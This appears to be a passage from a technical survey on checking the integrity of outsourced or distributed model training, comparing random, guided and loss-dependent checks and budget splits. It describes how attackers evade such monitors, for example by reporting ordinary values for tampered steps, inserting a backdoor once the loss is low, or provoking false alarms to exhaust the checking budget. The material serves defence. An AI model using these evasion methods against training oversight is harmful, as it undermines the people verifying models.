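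For each type of tampering, Xia and colleagues calculated how many checks each method needed for a 90% chance of choosing at least one tampered step. They then timed that many checks on an honest 100-step run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Tampering | Tampered steps in the suspicious group | Uniform checks | Guided checks | Change in checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by 4 at five steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
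| Learning rate multiplied by 4 at ten steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

In the first row, the number of checks fell by 68%, but the time fell by only 49%. Each audit has to load the model no matter how few steps it checks, and separate checks may replay the same steps.

The pattern was similar in 200-step runs of a model with 7 billion parameters. Three of the five learning-rate changes fell in the suspicious group in every run, so 19 guided checks were as good as 74 uniform ones. For skipped updates, the guided method needed 92 checks in two runs and 33 in the third. A provider can also defeat the ranking by reporting ordinary values for the steps it tampers with. When the researchers simulated this, no tampered step fell in the suspicious group, and the guided method again needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for uniform checks.

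The savings are hard to achieve in practice because the researchers knew which steps were false when they chose the number of checks. A real auditor doesn't know whether 12 checks are enough, so it has to run 46 if it wants a guarantee.

In the 100-step test, a wrong ranking did limited damage because the suspicious group contained only 15 steps, which left the auditor 31 checks to use elsewhere. In the 100,000-step run, the group would contain 15,000 steps, more than the auditor can check. Of 1,000 checks, 800 would go to the group and 200 would be spread over all the steps not yet checked. Steps outside the group would then be checked at a rate of about 0.2% instead of 1%, and the chance of catching a quiet attack on 300 of them would fall from 95% to 45%. With 500 checks for the group and 500 spread over the unchecked steps, the chance would be 78%.

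### Raising the check rate with the loss

Gupta and Vaidya propose a way to combine the methods during training. The coordinator checks rounds at random, but the check rate q depends on the current loss ℓ. In each round, the coordinator chooses the q between 0 and 1 that minimises

(1 − λ) · (A · q)² + λ · (B · (1 − q))²

Here A = 2f/(2f+1), so A · q is the largest expected loss of computation efficiency when up to f workers are bad. B is the probability that at least one bad worker tampers in a given round, so B · (1 − q) is the probability that the coordinator uses a false gradient. If each of the f workers tampers with probability p, then B = 1 − (1 − p)^f. The weight λ = 1 − e^(−ℓ) rises from 0 towards 1 as the loss ℓ grows, which puts more weight on avoiding false gradients and less on efficiency.

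Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = (e^ℓ − 1) · B² / (A² + (e^ℓ − 1) · B²)

For two bad workers that each tamper 5% of the time, the check rates are:

| Loss | Check rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 2 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.95% |
| 0.1 | 0.16% |

Gupta and Vaidya reason that correct updates matter most when the loss is high, because the model still needs a lot of training. But the formula raises the check rate whenever the loss is high, even if that loss is normal. A language model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so the coordinator would check almost every round at the start of honest training. The models in Altenbernd and colleagues' tests still had a loss above 3 at the end, which would keep the check rate above 20%.

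The rule works worst against attacks that leave the loss low. Suppose honest training lowers a classifier's loss from 0.5 to 0.1. The check rate then falls from 0.95% to 0.16%, and the mean delay before the coordinator catches a persistent attacker rises from about 105 rounds to 640. An attacker with a backdoor that hardly affects the loss can wait until the loss is low to begin. Late detection is also most harmful at this stage, because the run may end before the coordinator can repair the model.

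The coordinator also has to guess how often bad workers tamper. If it assumes 1% instead of 5%, the check rate at a loss of 3 falls from 22% to 1.2%. The rule therefore checks less often when the coordinator expects rare tampering, even though rare tampering is harder to catch. Measuring the loss is a smaller problem. Gupta and Vaidya suggest having the workers compute it and discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging, which limits how much a dishonest minority can change the result.

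Gupta and Vaidya don't test the rule in experiments. A safer version would keep a minimum check rate and check more often only when the loss is higher than expected for that stage of training. The minimum rate would keep some checks running during attacks that don't noticeably raise the loss. Gupta and Vaidya also suggest checking outlying gradients more often than ordinary ones. That approach would also need a minimum check rate for gradients that look normal.

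### Testing machines when their risk is high

A machine's history can also help decide when to check it. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tests the machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud for failures and slow performance. The system was an early example of weighing the resources a check uses against the risk of skipping it, though it doesn't check whether training results are correct.

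SuperBench considers testing when a machine joins the cluster, when a customer's job is about to start on it and when someone reports a problem. It also reviews existing machines regularly. Each time, it follows the same procedure:

1. A statistical model estimates each machine's chance of an incident from its history, including its running time and its previous incidents.
2. SuperBench combines these estimates for all the machines in the job. With 100 machines that each have a 1% risk, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.
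3. If the combined risk is below a threshold, it skips the tests. Otherwise it keeps adding the test that reduces the risk most per minute until the risk is acceptable or no tests are left.

Xiong and colleagues simulated 30 days of cluster activity. Running every test before each job and after each incident took 100 hours per machine, while selective testing took 8. Machines spent more time working under selective testing, so the average time between incidents was 262 hours, compared with 236 under the full set, even though each machine had slightly more incidents. The simulation assumed that the full set of tests finds every problem, which is optimistic for silent data corruption.

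A coordinator could use the same idea to set check rates for individual machines. In Xiong and colleagues' data, an average of 719 hours passed between a machine's first incident and its second, but only 152 hours between its twentieth and its twenty-first. A machine's record is therefore useful for predicting hardware faults, but less useful against attackers, who can behave well to earn a good record and then cheat.

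### Dividing 1,000 steps

The checking budget has three parts:

budget = monitoring + false alarms × cost per alarm + scheduled checks × cost per check

All overhead is measured in training steps. Real alarms also take computation, but there are normally few of them, and the coordinator has to repair the damage whichever method finds it. Work that fits into idle time, as much of AEGIS's verification does, adds little because it doesn't slow the run. The overhead of checking grows in proportion to the check rate. Su and colleagues found that lowering OPFL's check rate from 10% to 5% and then 1% reduced its overhead almost proportionally.

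The 100,000-step run has a verification budget equal to the compute of 1,000 training steps. With random single-step checks alone, the coordinator can check 1% of steps. Suppose it also uses a monitor that raises 61 false alarms per run, an estimate based on TrainSDC's measured rate, and recomputes one step after each alarm. If the monitor itself adds no overhead, 939 steps remain for random checks. If it slows training by 0.6%, as Altenbernd and colleagues' monitor did for their largest model, the overhead uses another 600 steps of the budget and leaves 339.

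| | Random checks alone | With a free monitor | With a monitor costing 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| False alarms | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| Random checks | 1,000 | 939 | 339 |
| Check rate (q) | 1% | 0.94% | 0.34% |
| Mean delay for a persistent attack that the monitor can't see | 100 steps | 106 steps | 295 steps |
| Chance of catching an invisible attack of 300 steps | 95% | 94% | 64% |

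A free monitor is therefore nearly always worth having, as long as each alarm leads to only a short check. A monitor that uses more than half the budget is worthwhile only if it detects a large share of attacks. Suppose every attack is persistent, and the monitor either detects it at the first step or never does. The monitor that uses 0.6% then lowers the average delay only if it can detect more than two thirds of attacks, while the free monitor needs to detect only about 6%. Against an attacker who studies the monitor before choosing a method, that share may be close to zero.

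The coordinator can reduce the monitor's share of the budget by running it on a random tenth of the steps, as AEGIS does with its checksums. Monitoring then uses 60 steps of the budget and false alarms about six, which leaves 934 random checks. On average, a persistent attack is caught after about ten steps if the monitor can detect it and 107 if it can't. This split is better than random checks alone even if the monitor can detect only 7% of attacks. Sampling suits monitors that judge each step separately, since a monitor that compares neighbouring steps, like Altenbernd and colleagues', has to measure both. A sampled monitor also runs during only a tenth of attacks that last a single step.

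If each alarm triggers a 100-step replay, the 61 false alarms alone exceed the budget. The budget runs out at around step 16,000 even if the monitor uses none of it. With the 0.6% monitor, the budget covers only four replays and runs out at around step 6,600.

The coordinator could first recompute only the flagged step, then replay the full segment if the results differ. This works on the company's own machines, which still hold the data for the step. A provider that saves its state every 100 steps would have to replay from the last saved state, about 50 steps back on average, so 61 replays would still take about 3,000 steps. The coordinator could instead raise the monitor's limit. With a tenth as many false alarms, six 100-step replays would take 600 steps and leave room for 400 random checks, provided that running the monitor uses none of the budget.

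The coordinator should also reserve a fixed part of the budget for randomly scheduled checks and not spend it on checks triggered by alarms. An attacker who provokes false alarms can then exhaust only the rest of the budget, and the random checks continue at the same rate.

### Which mix suits which case

For hardware faults, it makes sense to spend most of the budget on sensors, because faults don't avoid them and quick detection limits the damage. Scheduled replay and hardware tests are still necessary for parts of training that no sensor covers, such as the part where AEGIS missed a faulty GPU.

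Triggered checks are also the better choice against loud attacks, as long as the coordinator computes the monitored signal itself or recomputes enough of the reported values. Dolatabadi and colleagues' monitor, SENTINEL, detected the loudest attacks within a few steps. It also sometimes flagged honest workers, so the coordinator should run a full check before banning a worker.

If an attack persists without triggering the monitor, nearly all of the budget should go to random checks, because the monitor adds no protection and every step it uses lowers the rate of random checks.

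A 1% budget gives little protection against a quiet attack that lasts one step, however the coordinator splits the budget between scheduled and triggered checks. The coordinator therefore has to rely mainly on clipping to limit the damage.

SciCheck's fabricated runs showed that providers can skip work and submit invented statistics. The coordinator should therefore rely on a few random replays backed by a penalty.

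| Case | Monitor and triggered checks | Scheduled checks | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults | Sensors on every machine, with recomputation after each alarm | Periodic replay and hardware tests | Rare faults in operations without sensors |
| Loud attacks | Signals that the coordinator computes, with a full check before any ban | A small random share | Attackers who learn the limit and stay below it |
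| Quiet persistent attacks | Only signals that are almost free | Nearly the whole budget, on random steps chosen after workers commit | Short attacks, and changes within the full check's tolerance |
| One-step attacks | A monitor on every step for loud attacks, with clipping to limit the damage | More random checks in the phases most valuable to an attacker | Most quiet attacks |
| Providers that skip work | Reported statistics, used only to direct some of the checks | Random replay after the provider commits, backed by a penalty | Small amounts of skipped work when the penalty is weak |
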